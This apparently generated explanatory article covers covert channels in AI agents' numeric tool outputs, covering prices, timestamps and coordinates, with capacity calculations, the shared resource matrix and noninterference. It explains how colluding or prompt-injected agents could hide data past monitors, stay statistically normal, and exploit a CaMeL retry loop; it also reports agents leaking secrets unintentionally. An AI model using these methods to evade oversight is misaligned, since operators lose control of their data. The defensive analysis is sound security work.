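# Hidden information channels in the numeric outputs of tool-using AI agents

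## What is a hidden channel in an agent's numbers?

A hidden channel is any way of passing information through outputs that someone permitted for another purpose. AI agents are language models that act by calling tools such as payment, calendar, mapping or database services. Many of their outputs are numbers, such as amounts, times, coordinates, quantities and identifiers. Often several numbers would work equally well, and the agent has to pick one. A reader who knows or works out what the choice depended on can learn something from it. Computer scientists have worked on the general problem since 1973, and most of the vocabulary comes from operating-system security, cryptography and information theory.

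### Lampson's bill

The starting point is *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), which asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the program passing that data back to the program's owner. Lampson called the program a service. Unlike wrong answers, which are themselves evidence of a fault, a leak generally leaves the customer with no evidence.

Lampson's note lists seven ways a service can leak a customer's data. A crude one is to write the data into a file that the service's owner collects later. A subtler one is to make the charges on the bill depend on the data, since the owner must get a copy of the bill. Lampson thought that if the customer insists on a suitably restricted form of bill, the leak shrinks to "a few bits or tens of bits". Ten bits can identify one item among 1,024, and thirty bits can identify one among about a billion, so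 the leak is small but not negligible. To eliminate it, the customer, rather than the service, would have to determine what the bill contains.

Lampson sorted the leaks into three classes. Storage channels use anything the system keeps that the service can write and an outsider can read, such as a temporary file. Covert channels, in Lampson's narrow sense, are paths "not intended for information transfer at all". For example, a program might vary its load on the machine while a neighbouring program measures the changes in its own performance. Legitimate channels are meant to carry information out, but the service adds extra information to them. The bill is a legitimate channel because the owner has a right to it and everybody expects it to contain numbers, so the only problem is how the service arrives at those numbers.

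An agent's payment amount or booking time is a legitimate channel in Lampson's terms. The tool requires the number, the operator wants the agent to send it, and no access rule forbids it.

The terminology has since changed. Millen (1999), in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, reported that specialists had come to call storage and timing channels "covert" and to treat abuse of legitimate channels as "information hiding". Smuggling data in network packet headers was also called a covert channel, mostly because, according to Millen, the term "information hiding" did not yet exist. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of the US Defense Department's criteria for trusted computers, instead defines a covert channel by policy, as any channel that a program can exploit to transfer information in violation of the system's security policy. Under that definition, the agent's payment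 amount becomes a covert channel when it carries something the operator's policy forbids, regardless of how Lampson would have classified it. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, concluded that the same flow can be a covert channel under one policy and an authorised message under another. The term "hidden channel" covers all of these cases, which avoids the disagreement over definitions.

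### One tool call and who reads it

An agent that arranges deliveries for a small manufacturer books a courier by sending a tool call, a structured request made of named fields. Three of the fields hold numbers: an offered price of $42.50, a pickup time of 14:20, and a map coordinate for the pickup point. The courier would have accepted $40 or more, and the manufacturer would have paid up to $45. Any time between 14:00 and 15:00 would have suited the warehouse, and any point along the loading bay would have brought the driver to the right door. A field's slack is the set of values that would serve the task and pass inspection. If there is no slack, the agent cannot convey information through its choice of values, because it has no choice to make.

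The setting has three parties. The agent sends the number. The receiver is whoever reads the hidden information, if there is any. It could be the courier firm, another agent with access to the bookings database, or a later run of the same model that looks up old bookings. The receiver only needs to see the number somewhere, so the tool itself may play no part in the hidden communication. The monitor is a person, program or model that inspects the agent's outputs and may flag, change or block them.

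Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, describe much the same setup for text messages. The sender is an assistant on a user's device with access to private emails or health records, the receiver is a cloud agent that needs none of that information, and an auditor at the boundary reads every outgoing message. They assume the auditor knows a great deal, including exactly how often each message occurs, but has no trustworthy record of which private facts lay behind which message. The monitor in the courier example has the same limitation. It can check that a price of $42.50 is reasonable, but it cannot see what the agent had read just before choosing it.

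### How the information gets in

Private information can end up in an agent's choice of numbers for different reasons. The agent may hide it there deliberately, picking values that tell a receiver something the operator would not allow, for example because the two are colluding. This requires them to share some understanding of what the choices mean.

An outsider can also plant the instruction. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, assumes that a poisoned tool result, a malicious add-on or a doctored web page has already compromised the agent, and that the outsider knows what to look for in its outputs. The model can leak information this way just by following the text it is given, without having a goal of its own. *Silent Egress* (2026) reports leaks of this kind through agents' tool calls. Evaluations that check only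 the agent's written answers miss them.

Agents can also leak information when nobody intends it. In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) gave web-browsing agents an errand that required reading a private fact about the user on one site, then a second errand on another site. The second site offered options matching each possible value of the fact, plus a general option that completed the errand and revealed nothing. For example, one agent read a trade union's membership list and then had to register the user for a community event, either through the union or without naming any organisation. The user had told the agent in advance not to disclose personal details to any website, and no page contained a malicious instruction.

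Across 9,760 sessions with six models, agents that held a secret chose the option matching it 61.1% of the time. In the affiliation scenario, the rate was 90.3%. In sessions where agents had written in their notes that they must not share the secret, they still gave it away 56.7% of the time. An agent with a fixed preference for one option would match some secrets by chance, so the researchers rotated the secrets among the options and also ran sessions in which the agent had read nothing. The agents chose among links and registration routes, so the 61.1% figure should not be applied to amounts or coordinates. A secret can still influence a number in the same way. An agent that has just read that its employer is short of cash may open with a lower offer, and a courier who sees many such offers could learn something about the employer's bank balance.

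The remedy depends on the cause of the leak. Blocking planted instructions does not stop an agent that leaks information while trying to be helpful, and a model that would not collude can still follow instructions planted in a web page. Limits on the numbers an agent can output work whatever the cause.

### The prisoners' problem

Cryptographers met the same problem in arms control. According to *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998), the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. The sensors were supposed to report some facts, such as the number of missiles, but not others, such as their location. Each side therefore had to work out how the other's equipment might secretly send forbidden data. The application was classified, so in 1983 Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories presented the problem to academics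 as a puzzle. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden carries and reads all their letters. They will be put in solitary confinement if they send encrypted letters, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look harmless.

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes the smallest possible case. Two different ciphertexts decrypt to the same agreed message. The host country decrypts whichever one arrives, finds the message it expected, and correctly concludes that the message hides nothing. But the receiver learns one extra bit from which ciphertext was sent. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. Two equally acceptable prices for a courier can carry a bit in the same way.

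Anderson and Petitcolas also distinguish passive wardens, who only read messages, from active ones, who alter what they pass on. Twentieth-century postal censors were active wardens. They deleted lovers' X's from letters and moved the hands of watches in shipments in case the positions meant something. Similarly, an active monitor can round an agent's amounts, such as prices, before delivery because the exact digits might carry a message.

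### Storage and timing

Operating-system security has two kinds of covert channel, which differ in how the signal travels. In a storage channel, one program writes something, directly or indirectly, and another reads it. Gligor's example uses the Unix rule that only an empty directory can be deleted. A program with access to secrets either puts a file in the directory or leaves it empty. A program without that access then tries to delete the directory and learns one bit from whether the deletion succeeds. In a timing channel, the sender varies its use of the machine and the receiver measures a resulting delay, such as the wait for its turn on the processor.

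For an agent, the amount in a payment record is a storage channel, while the moment at which the call arrives is a timing channel. A pickup time of 14:20 is also a storage channel, because it is a value written into a record, even though it refers to a time. But if the courier's system then acts at 14:20, anyone watching the gate can learn the same choice by noting the time. Wray (1992) discussed channels that fit neither class clearly, and Gligor, who kept the distinction only to match the official criteria, granted that in theory there is no fundamental difference. In practice, the distinction still helps a defender decide where to intervene, since rounding a field does not change when the call arrives.

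Agents also have channels that fit the old scheme loosely. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that runs AI agents, forbids them raw data streams but lists four channels that remain: the timing of calls, the size of outputs, whether the agent makes a call, and the selection among several legitimate contents. Its examples of selection are summaries, phrasings and orderings, but choosing among interchangeable numbers works the same way.

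### Bits, entropy, mutual information and capacity

Stating how much information a channel can carry requires four definitions, all of which come from Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) or are close to his.

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely possibilities, such as a fair coin flip. A choice among N equally likely possibilities contains log₂ N bits. Shannon gives the example of a digit wheel on a desk calculator, which has ten positions and so stores about 3⅓ bits.

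Entropy extends this to unequal odds. It measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

with the sum running over the possible outcomes and p the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because most of the time the result is no surprise. A coin with two heads has none.

Mutual information is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, on average. Write X for what the sender knows and Y for what the receiver sees; then

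I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains after seeing Y. Suppose someone flips a fair coin and reports the result over a line so bad that one report in a hundred comes out wrong. It is tempting to credit the line with 0.99 bits per flip. Shannon's answer is 0.919, since the listener does not know which reports are the wrong ones. If the line turns every report into pure chance, half the reports will still be right, and the mutual information is zero. The listener could have flipped a coin at home.

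The same measure shows why monitors have trouble. Suppose a private fact is equally likely to be true or false, and an agent picks each of two equally good prices half the time. If the choice doesn't depend on the fact, the mutual information between them is zero. If the fact always determines the choice, it is one bit. Someone who sees only the prices sees an even split in both cases and can't tell them apart. Pandey and colleagues base their argument on this limit. The definition also doesn't require intent, so it applies to the agents in AgentTell as well as to a pair of conspirators.

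Capacity is the largest mutual information a sender can achieve by using the channel as well as possible:

C = max I(X;Y)

where the maximum runs over all the ways of distributing the inputs. Take the bad line again. A sender who reports heads and tails equally often gets 0.919 bits through per flip, and that is the line's capacity. A sender who reports heads nine times in ten gets only about 0.41. At a thousand reports a second the capacity is 919 bits per second, a rate that security writers tend to call "bandwidth" (an abuse of terminology, as Gligor admits). Shannon also proved that suitable coding brings the errors as close to zero as anyone likes at any rate below capacity. Noise therefore slows a hidden channel without closing it, and Lampson had already pointed out that even a tiny effect on system performance can carry data reliably, provided the effect is not zero.

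A channel's capacity is the most information it can carry. A field with 32 interchangeable values, which the receiver reads without error, has a capacity of five bits per call even if the agent has never used it to hide anything.

### Why ordinary filters miss it

Metere divides the filters that operators usually put around agents into control of destinations and control of content. An allowlist limits which servers an agent may contact, and a content scanner looks for recognisable strings such as passwords, access keys or customer records. Metere considers both necessary but argues that neither stops a message that goes to an approved address, contains no recognisable secret and looks ordinary. Metere then tests hidden channels in text, images, sound and message timing. None of the tests uses numeric fields, but the argument applies to numbers at least as well.

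In the courier example, the booking service is on the allowlist because the agent could not do its job without it. A scanner that compares $42.50 with a list of known secrets finds no match because the secret does not appear in the field in any form. Any information lies in the agent's choice to send $42.50 when it could have sent $42.75. A range check also misses the leak, since slack by definition consists of values that pass inspection. Catching the leak from a single call would require knowing what the agent would have sent if the private fact had been different.

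Blocking suspicious calls cannot eliminate the leak either. Metere concedes that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message, and therefore proposes that defenders measure the remaining capacity and reduce it until a password or customer record cannot leak at a useful rate.

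## How many bits can an amount, a timestamp or a coordinate carry?

Metere's plan to measure the remaining capacity needs a starting figure, and for a single field that figure comes from counting. Suppose the field's slack contains N values. Write X for what the agent conveys and Y for the value the receiver reads. Mutual information is symmetric, so I(X;Y) also equals H(Y) − H(Y|X). The last term is never negative, so the receiver learns at most H(Y). The entropy of a quantity with N possible values is highest when all N are equally likely, and then it is log₂ N. Hence

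C ≤ log₂ N bits per use

The two sides are equal if the agent can use each value with any frequency and the receiver reads every value without error. Doubling the slack adds one bit, and each free decimal digit adds 3.32 bits.

The bound requires no statistics about the agent's behaviour. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies it to agents whose outputs must pass a type-checked boundary before anything acts on them. If only N distinct outputs can pass, each message leaks at most log₂ N bits, even if an attacker controls the model, and processing after the boundary cannot increase this limit.

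The number of bits an amount can carry depends on how many values the agent is free to choose from, which may be far fewer than the field allows. According to *Supported currencies*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, most card payments allow amounts of up to 12 digits. If the agent could choose all 12 freely, they would carry nearly 40 bits. An agent that has to pay an invoice for $42.50 can't choose the amount, so it can't hide any bits there.

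### Three fields and a hundred calls

Stripe takes payment amounts in whole cents, so 1099 means $10.99. If the task fixes the dollars and nobody cares about the cents, the agent can choose among 100 values, which carry 6.64 bits (log₂ 100). Some payment systems for agents use much smaller units. Avalanche, a blockchain network, documents a payment protocol called x402 in which software pays in USDC, a digital dollar with six decimal places. Each cent then contains 10,000 steps, which can carry 13.3 bits and would not show on a statement rounded to the cent.

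If a delivery must happen within a given hour and the tool requires a time to the second, the agent can choose among 3,600 values, so the timestamp can carry 11.8 bits. A tool that accepted only minutes would leave 60 values, or 5.9 bits, and one that required milliseconds would leave 3.6 million, or 21.8 bits.

Of the three, coordinates can carry the most bits. *The GeoJSON Format* (Butler, 2016), a standard for map data, notes that six decimal places of a degree amount to about 10 centimetres and that common software writes six by default. Near the equator, one step in the sixth decimal place is 11.1 centimetres, so if any point in a 100-metre square is acceptable, the agent can choose from about 900 values on each axis. This gives 9.8 bits per axis, or 19.6 for the pair. At 60° north, a degree of longitude is half as long, so the square contains twice as many east-west values, which adds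 one bit.

Butler advises software writers to consider the cost of needless precision, mainly because it makes files bigger: going from six decimals to 15 can nearly double the size of a detailed map. It would also add nearly 60 bits to the pair. The steps would then be about as wide as an atom, so the extra digits are no use to a driver. (Ordinary 64-bit floating-point numbers cannot always hold the last of those digits, so the full gain depends on software passing the coordinate along as text.)

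If one call contains all three fields, and any amount can appear with any timestamp and any coordinate, the numbers of options multiply, so the bits add, giving 6.64 + 11.8 + 19.6, or about 38 in total. An agent that makes 100 such calls a day could convey about 3,800 bits. That is about 475 characters of plain text at 8 bits each, or 0.04 bits per second, the unit used in the older literature.

That figure is a ceiling because every assumption behind it favours the sender. The first is that the fields are independent, although an evening pickup may cost more and a pickup point has to be somewhere a van can stop. The second is that the agent chooses every value equally often, which few innocent agents would do. The third is that the receiver sees every digit of every call and knows what the choices mean. An agent that leaks by accident has no code agreed with a receiver and will usually convey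 far less.

This ceiling applies only to these three fields. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) points out that an agent's carrier, unlike a picture or a sound file, is an open-ended space of messages, timings and tool actions, which a capable model can reshape as it goes. The sum above leaves out any bits an agent could send by making a 101st call or by making the same hundred calls in a different order.

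### Numbers that have to look normal

The prices people set often end in a zero, and the meetings they schedule tend to start on the hour. An agent that used every ending equally often would eventually stand out, so an agent that has to look normal can hide fewer bits in these values.

In *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, Wang and Moulin calculate how many bits numbers can carry if they must have exactly the innocent distribution, meaning that each value occurs as often as it does when nobody is hiding anything. No statistical test can then tell numbers that carry a message from those that don't. If the sender may choose the values freely and the monitor only reads them, the capacity is H(S), the entropy of the innocent distribution. It equals log₂ N, where N is the number of possible values, only if innocent agents use all N values equally often.

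Suppose the last digit of a price is 0 in 55% of innocent cases and each of the other nine digits turns up 5% of the time. The entropy is

H = −0.55 log₂ 0.55 − 9 × 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.47 + 1.94 = 2.42 bits

A digit free of this constraint could carry 3.32 bits, so the agent loses about a quarter of its capacity by looking normal. Over 100 calls it can convey 242 bits instead of 332. The loss may seem small for a digit that is zero more than half the time, but although each zero carries little information, each of the rarer digits carries 4.3 bits.

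What counts as normal also depends on what information the monitor has. Wang and Moulin assume that the innocent values are independent draws from one known distribution, which they call a simplifying approximation. Suppose the distribution above, in which 55% of last digits are zero, comes from two suppliers with equal shares of the business. One always quotes round prices, and the other's last digits are evenly spread. If the monitor has only the pooled prices, the agent can send 2.42 bits per call. If the monitor also uses the supplier for each price, which is already in the record, the agent has to send a zero every time it deals with the first supplier and can send 3.32 bits with the second, so the average falls to 1.66.

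The agent also needs to know the distribution of innocent values. Dedić, Itkis and colleagues (2008), in *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography*, studied senders who can draw examples of normal traffic but know almost nothing else about it. For such a sender, the number of examples needed to convey w bits per message securely and reliably grows as 2 to the power w. Five bits require tens of examples, and 38 bits require at least tens of billions. This lower bound does not apply to a sender who already knows the distribution. It therefore gives real protection when the traffic consists of photographs, which nobody can describe by formula, but much weaker protection for the cents of a payment, because an agent with access to past payments can tabulate how often each ending occurs.

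### Precision and judgement

The three fields above all have precision slack, meaning that the task determines the value only roughly, the format requires more digits, and no one has a reason to prefer one set of digits to another. Judgement slack, by contrast, arises when the options differ in ways people care about but are about equally good overall, as when choosing an opening price or one of several good routes.

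A single number can have both. In the courier example, any price from $40 to $45 would do. Excluding $45 itself, there are 500 possible prices, or 8.97 bits. The choice among five whole-dollar levels accounts for 2.32 of those bits and the cents for the other 6.64. Nobody cares about the cents, so rounding to whole dollars can remove most of the capacity. The remaining 2.32 bits are harder to remove, because settling the price is part of the agent's task for the manufacturer.

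Judgement slack is also harder to count. We can count the 100 possible endings in cents from the format, but somebody has to decide which routes are equally good. If eight are, the choice can carry three bits. A dispatcher who knows the roads and would accept only two of them reduces this to one bit without changing the format.

*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication* (Huo and Xiang, 2026) models a related problem. It groups symbols with the same meaning into classes, much as $42.17 and $42.63 mean the same to someone who only cares about the dollars. A fixed random rule picks the symbol within a class, so the sender can hide a message only in the choice of class. The paper's examples show that coarser classes reduce capacity. A monitor that replaced the agent's cents with random ones would create much the same situation, because the agent could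 then hide a message only in the dollar amount, where that amount is a matter of judgement.

Some fields, such as the amount on an invoice or the account number of a known supplier, have neither sort of slack. Payment rules can also fix some digits. Stripe requires amounts in Icelandic krónur to have two decimals for backward compatibility, but both must be 0, so they carry no information.

An amount that an agent cannot change may still depend on a choice made earlier. Vitwit, a software company whose service settles x402 payments, describes a scheme in which the payer authorises exactly the amount required, and the service checks the match before it settles. The paying agent cannot vary the amount, but whoever set it may have had wide latitude, and in a market of agents that may be another agent. Similarly, an agent that cannot alter a shop's total can still influence it if it chooses what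 goes in the basket.

### What reaches the receiver

The capacity of a field also depends on how much the receiver can see. A courier firm sees the price, the time and the pickup point, while a bank may see only the amount and the date. A receiver who sees only the monthly total of 100 payments, each with free cents, can learn at most 13.3 bits, because the cents can add up to only 9,901 different sums. Someone who read the same payments one by one could learn 664 bits.

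A value may also change before it reaches the receiver. Stripe converts a charge when the seller's bank account uses another currency, and it rounds certain invoices in Ugandan shillings to whole shillings. These changes destroy information only when they turn different values into the same one. If $42.50 and $42.51 convert to different amounts in euros, a receiver who knows the exchange rate can recover the original amount. If a booking system drops the seconds from a time, 60 values become one, and anyone reading the booking system's record gets only 5.9 of the 11.8 bits in the worked example. The agent's own log may still contain the seconds, in which case a receiver with access to it gets all 11.8 bits.

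Lost and reordered messages are another obstacle to a hidden channel. Dedić and colleagues point out that a sender and receiver who must keep count of their messages have trouble when some are lost, because they would have to hide the count too. They add that the problem disappears if each message already includes a sending time or a sequence number. Payment and booking records usually include one or the other, so this obstacle protects tool calls less than many older kinds of traffic.

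### When each departure has a cost

Slack divides values into acceptable and unacceptable, but in real tasks some acceptable values are often worse than others. For example, every cent above the courier's minimum costs the manufacturer a cent. *Information-theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding* (O'Sullivan and Moulin, 2003) gives a general theory for this situation, using a limit on distortion instead of a fixed set of values. Distortion is any measure of how far a number is from what it should have been, such as money wasted or metres off target.

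In terms of agents, let S be the number that an agent with nothing to hide would have sent. The agent sends X instead, and the average distortion between S and X may not exceed a limit D₁. An active monitor may then change X into Y, within its own limit D₂, since a monitor that altered payments too much would ruin the task. The receiver sees Y. The agent and receiver choose their code to get as much through as possible, and the monitor, which knows the code in general but not any secret the two share, picks the alteration that does most damage. Liu and Li (2026), in *One-Shot Information Hiding and Compound Wiretap Channels*, restate the capacity of this game. If the agent and receiver share no extra data, it is

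C = max min [ I(U;Y) − I(U;S) ]

where the maximum runs over the agent's ways of hiding within D₁ and the minimum over the monitor's ways of altering within D₂. U is an auxiliary quantity that stands for the coded message. The first term is what the received number reveals about it. The second term subtracts the part that depends on the number the agent should have sent, which the agent is not free to choose.

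When the monitor alters nothing, the formula reduces to the entropy of X for someone who already knows S. With N equally good values, that is log₂ N. Suppose instead that the agent ought to offer the courier's minimum and may overpay by any amount on a single call, but its average overpayment is limited. The capacity is 2 bits per call if that limit is one cent, 4.8 bits if it is ten cents, and 8.1 bits if it is a dollar. A budget check that cut the average overpayment from a dollar to a cent would therefore save the manufacturer 99% of the wasted money but still leave about a quarter of the capacity.

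In some cases, the receiver does not need to know S either. O'Sullivan and Moulin found that capacity is the same with or without that knowledge for small distortions and for data that follow a bell curve. A courier firm could therefore read a message in the prices without knowing what the manufacturer's agent would otherwise have offered. An operator who hides the details of the task from the receiver may get less protection than they hope.

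Wang and Moulin worked out a small case in which the monitor also alters values. The field has two values, equally common in innocent use, so a free choice between them would carry one bit. If the agent may depart from the innocent value in only one call in ten, their formula gives 0.47 bits per call. This falls to 0.39 bits if the monitor flips one value in a hundred, and to 0.14 if it flips one in ten. So even a monitor that changes as many values as the agent does not eliminate the channel, and it makes a tenth of the field's values wrong.

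All of these capacities describe long runs of calls. O'Sullivan and Moulin's theory also assumes that the receiver knows how the monitor alters the values. Liu and Li consider this reasonable for long messages, where the sender can use the first few symbols to find out, but doubtful for short ones. They prove results for a single use of the channel in which the receiver knows only a set of possible alterations. Their upper bound on the chance of error rises as the set grows, but this does not prove that a larger set stops the message. An agent that makes three calls and then shuts down has too few to make much use of the codes that bring errors close to zero, so the long-run figures probably overstate what it can convey reliably. An agent that makes 100 calls a day for a year has 36,500 calls in which to approach those figures.

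## How did classic analysis find and measure covert channels, and does it work on agents?

Counting slack gives the capacity of a field that somebody already suspects, but operating-system analysts had to find their channels first. Under the US Defense Department's criteria for trusted computers, a developer seeking one of the higher ratings had to search the system thoroughly for covert channels and then determine the maximum rate of each. UC Davis' *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) still lists the shared resource matrix and noninterference among the search methods.

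### The shared resource matrix

Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) sets out four conditions for a storage channel between a sender and a receiver who are not allowed to communicate. Both must have access to the same attribute of a shared resource, such as whether a file is locked. The sender must be able to change the attribute, and the receiver must be able to detect the change. The two must also have some way to start communicating and to keep their signals in order. An analyst can check the first three conditions from a table, but the fourth takes what Kemmerer called "imagination and insight".

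In Gligor's account, the analyst builds the table by first listing every operation the system offers to programs, working from manuals, a formal specification or the source code. Each operation gets a row and each shared variable gets a column (Kemmerer had them the other way round). The analyst writes R where an operation reads a variable and M where it modifies one. When the only source is a description in English, Kemmerer suggests looking for words such as "if" and "checks", which point to a read, and "set" and "replace", which point to a modification.

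The analyst then adds indirect reads. In Kemmerer's example, a login operation reads the password file and changes the list of active users. Any operation that reads the list might therefore reveal something about the passwords, so it gets an R in the password column too. The analyst repeats this until no new entries appear, which gives the table's transitive closure.

A column can support a channel only if it contains both an R and an M. For each of these columns, the analyst looks at who could send and who could receive, and gives each case one of four labels:

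- L if the two parties already have a legal channel, so that this one adds nothing
- N if the receiver would learn nothing useful
- S if the sender and the receiver are the same process
- P if there is a potential covert channel

For every P, the analyst then looks for a realistic scenario in which two programs could use the channel. Sometimes there is none, because the necessary conditions never arise in a running system.

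Kemmerer tried this on a toy system with eight file operations, and two attributes remained as potential channels. One was the set of processes that have a file open. A process with read-only access to the file sends one bit by either opening it or not. A process with write-only access then tries to lock the file and receives the bit from whether the lock succeeds.

### A matrix for the courier bookings

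In an extension of the earlier example, the manufacturer's delivery agent, here called the dispatch agent, is also allowed to read the firm's bank balance. An accounting program deducts the price of each booking from a monthly budget. A second agent handles customer support and must not learn anything from the dispatch agent. When the support agent requests approval for a $500 refund, the approval tool rejects the request if less than $500 of the budget is left.

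| Tool (and who calls it) | Bank balance | Offered price | Pickup time | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read accounts (dispatch agent) | R | | | |
| Book courier (dispatch agent) | | M | M | |
| View booking (courier firm) | | R | R | |
| Settle bookings (accounting program) | | R | | R, M |
| Request approval (support agent) | | (R) | | R |

The analyst adds the R in brackets after searching for indirect reads. The approval tool reads the budget, and the accounting program changes the budget according to the prices, so the support agent indirectly reads the prices. The analyst labels this P and looks for a scenario. Suppose $630 is left and three bookings are due. Bookings at $40 each leave $510 and the tool approves the refund, but at $45 each they leave $495 and it refuses. The dispatch agent can therefore send the support agent one bit, although the support agent never sees a price.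 If the budget stood at $2,000, no acceptable choice of prices would change the tool's decision, so the channel would have no scenario that day.

An analyst who inspected the fields one at a time would probably miss this channel because the two agents share no field. Finding such channels is the main reason to build a matrix for agents. Budgets, stock counts, queue positions and booking numbers can connect agents that share no tool.

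The other entries are less helpful. The price and the pickup time connect the dispatch agent to the courier firm, which is allowed to receive bookings. Kemmerer's rule therefore gives both an L, and the analyst drops them, even though this subject began with these channels. The rule makes sense where two processes with a legal channel may send anything through it, as in Kemmerer's file system. The manufacturer, however, lets its agent send the courier a price but does not want it to reveal the bank balance. For agents, an analyst should give an L only to pairs that may exchange everything the sender knows. The price and the pickup time then get a P, and the size of their slack shows how much information they can carry.

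### When the sender has no specification

Analysts of operating systems needed a description of the system's operations, but not of the sending program. They assumed that any untrusted program might contain a Trojan horse, a hidden part that works for somebody else, and might do whatever the system allowed. No document states which of a language model's inputs affect which of its outputs, but this matters less when the model is the sender, because an agent's tools usually come with descriptions of their operations.

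The descriptions may be incomplete, though. Gligor compared a matrix built from the manuals of Xenix, a version of Unix, with an automated analysis of the source code of Secure Xenix. Of the three variables compared, the manuals had led the analyst to miss about half of the relevant operations for one and a third for another. Millen recalled that people liked the matrix because they could use it with only a summary of commands, though this was not recommended. An operator whose agents use outside services is often in that position, able to read a service's documentation but not to check what else the service stores or shows to other customers. Kemmerer claimed only that the matrix increases confidence, without guaranteeing that the analyst finds every channel.

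A model that passes information from one tool to another is a bigger problem. In the table above, the dispatch agent reads the bank balance and sets the price, but no tool connects the two, so the balance column keeps its single R and drops out of the analysis. The analyst can fix this by adding a row for the agent, with an R for everything it reads and an M for everything it writes. Repeating the search for indirect reads then puts an R in the balance column for the courier firm, the accounting program and the support agent. But the same rule also adds an R for every email, invoice and web page the agent has read, whether or not it affects the price.

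Older tools also tended to report flows that did not exist. Gligor cites an analysis of SCOMP, a secure system from Honeywell, in which 68 flows failed an automatic check but only 14 caused covert channels. Another tool reported 117 illegal flows in a twenty-line program, and 116 were false. Analysts could rule out these false alarms by reading the code and working out when each flow could occur, but they have no comparable way to rule out flows through a model. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes tracking labels through a language model precisely enough to tell which inputs an output depends on as an open challenge. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes labelling each output with how much information it contains about each labelled input. That would replace each R in the model's row with a number of bits, but someone would still have to measure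 those numbers.

### Noninterference

Noninterference is a stricter standard than the matrix. Gligor credits its first general definition to Goguen and Meseguer, in 1982. Let w be a sequence of inputs to a system from all its users, ending with a request from the receiver Y. Let Y(w) be the answer that Y gets, and let w/X be the same sequence with every input from the sender X deleted. Then X does not interfere with Y if

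Y(w) = Y(w/X) for every possible w

In other words, the receiver would see exactly the same thing if the sender had never done anything.

Millen (1987), in *Covert Channel Capacity*, connected noninterference to Shannon's theory. If X does not interfere with Y, and X's inputs are independent of everyone else's, the mutual information between X's inputs and Y's outputs is zero. The converse is false, as Millen shows with a machine that has one switch, which three users can each flip and see. The sender interferes with the receiver, because deleting one flip reverses what the receiver sees. But if the third user is equally likely to flip the switch an odd or an even number of times, and the receiver can't find out which, the receiver learns nothing about the sender from the switch's position. The channel's capacity is one bit minus the entropy of the other users' contribution, so a receiver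 who knows that contribution gets the full bit. Noninterference is therefore a pessimistic test, equivalent to assuming that the receiver knows or controls what everyone else does.

The natural way to apply the test to an agent is to run the same task with and without the secret and compare the numbers. A model that samples its outputs at random may give different numbers even when nothing has changed, so the test has to compare probabilities. The probability of each number must be the same whatever the secret is. No finite number of runs can establish this for every task.

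Researchers can prove guarantees about the software around the model. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label, such as "secret" or "untrusted". The paper proves a probabilistic form of noninterference for all programs in the language, with the proof checked by the proof assistant Lean. The guarantee holds whatever the model does with its inputs. A conversation takes on the labels of all messages sent into it, so a price that the agent chose after reading the bank balance counts as secret, even if the balance had no effect on it. A tool that checks labels can then refuse the price. To let the booking go through, a programmer can have the model choose the price in a separate conversation that has never contained the balance.

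This solves the problem of the model's row by accepting all its false alarms and letting programmers keep conversations apart. It works well when the task does not need the secret. It helps much less when the agent must consult the budget to decide what to offer, because someone then has to approve releasing information, and the approved price can reveal more than intended.

The proof also excludes information leaked by whether a program finishes. Garby and colleagues show how this leak can grow in CaMeL, an earlier defence that tracks data through code written by the model. Whether CaMeL's security policy blocks a run can depend on a secret, which reveals one bit. Because the tracked code sat inside an untracked retry loop, an attacker could rerun the program with a different question each time and extract a whole 128-bit secret in 128 runs.

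### From signals to bits per second

Once analysts had found a usable channel, they had to estimate its rate. In an operating system, some signals take longer than others, and the time a signal takes can depend on the one before it. The 1993 guide uses a method Millen published in 1989, which counts how many different messages can be sent in a given time.

Suppose a channel has two states, 0 and 1, according to the last signal sent. From state 0, sending a 0 takes time a and sending a 1 takes time c. From state 1, sending a 0 takes time b and sending a 1 takes time d. Let N₀(t) be the number of different sequences of signals that start in state 0 and last exactly t, and define N₁(t) in the same way for state 1. Then

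N₀(t) = N₀(t − a) + N₁(t − c)

N₁(t) = N₀(t − b) + N₁(t − d)

since the first signal uses up its own time and leaves the rest for a shorter sequence. The capacity is the number of bits needed to number all the sequences, divided by their duration, as the duration grows:

C = lim log₂ N(t) / t

Over long periods both counts grow like a constant times xᵗ. Putting this into the two equations gives

1 − x⁻ᵃ − x⁻ᵈ + x⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵈ⁾ − x⁻⁽ᵇ⁺ᶜ⁾ = 0

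The largest solution x gives the capacity, C = log₂ x. A channel with more states has more equations of the same kind.

An agent might have two calls that serve a task equally well, one lasting 1 second and the other 2 seconds, and be free to make them in any order. The number of sequences that last exactly t seconds is then N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2). These counts are the Fibonacci numbers, so 89 different sequences fit exactly into ten seconds, which is about 6.5 bits. In the long run, the count grows by a factor of x each second, where 1/x + 1/x² = 1. This gives x ≈ 1.618 and a capacity of log₂ x ≈ 0.694 bits per second.

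Tsai and Gligor had published a simpler formula in 1988:

B = b / (Tᵣ + Tₛ + 2T_cs)

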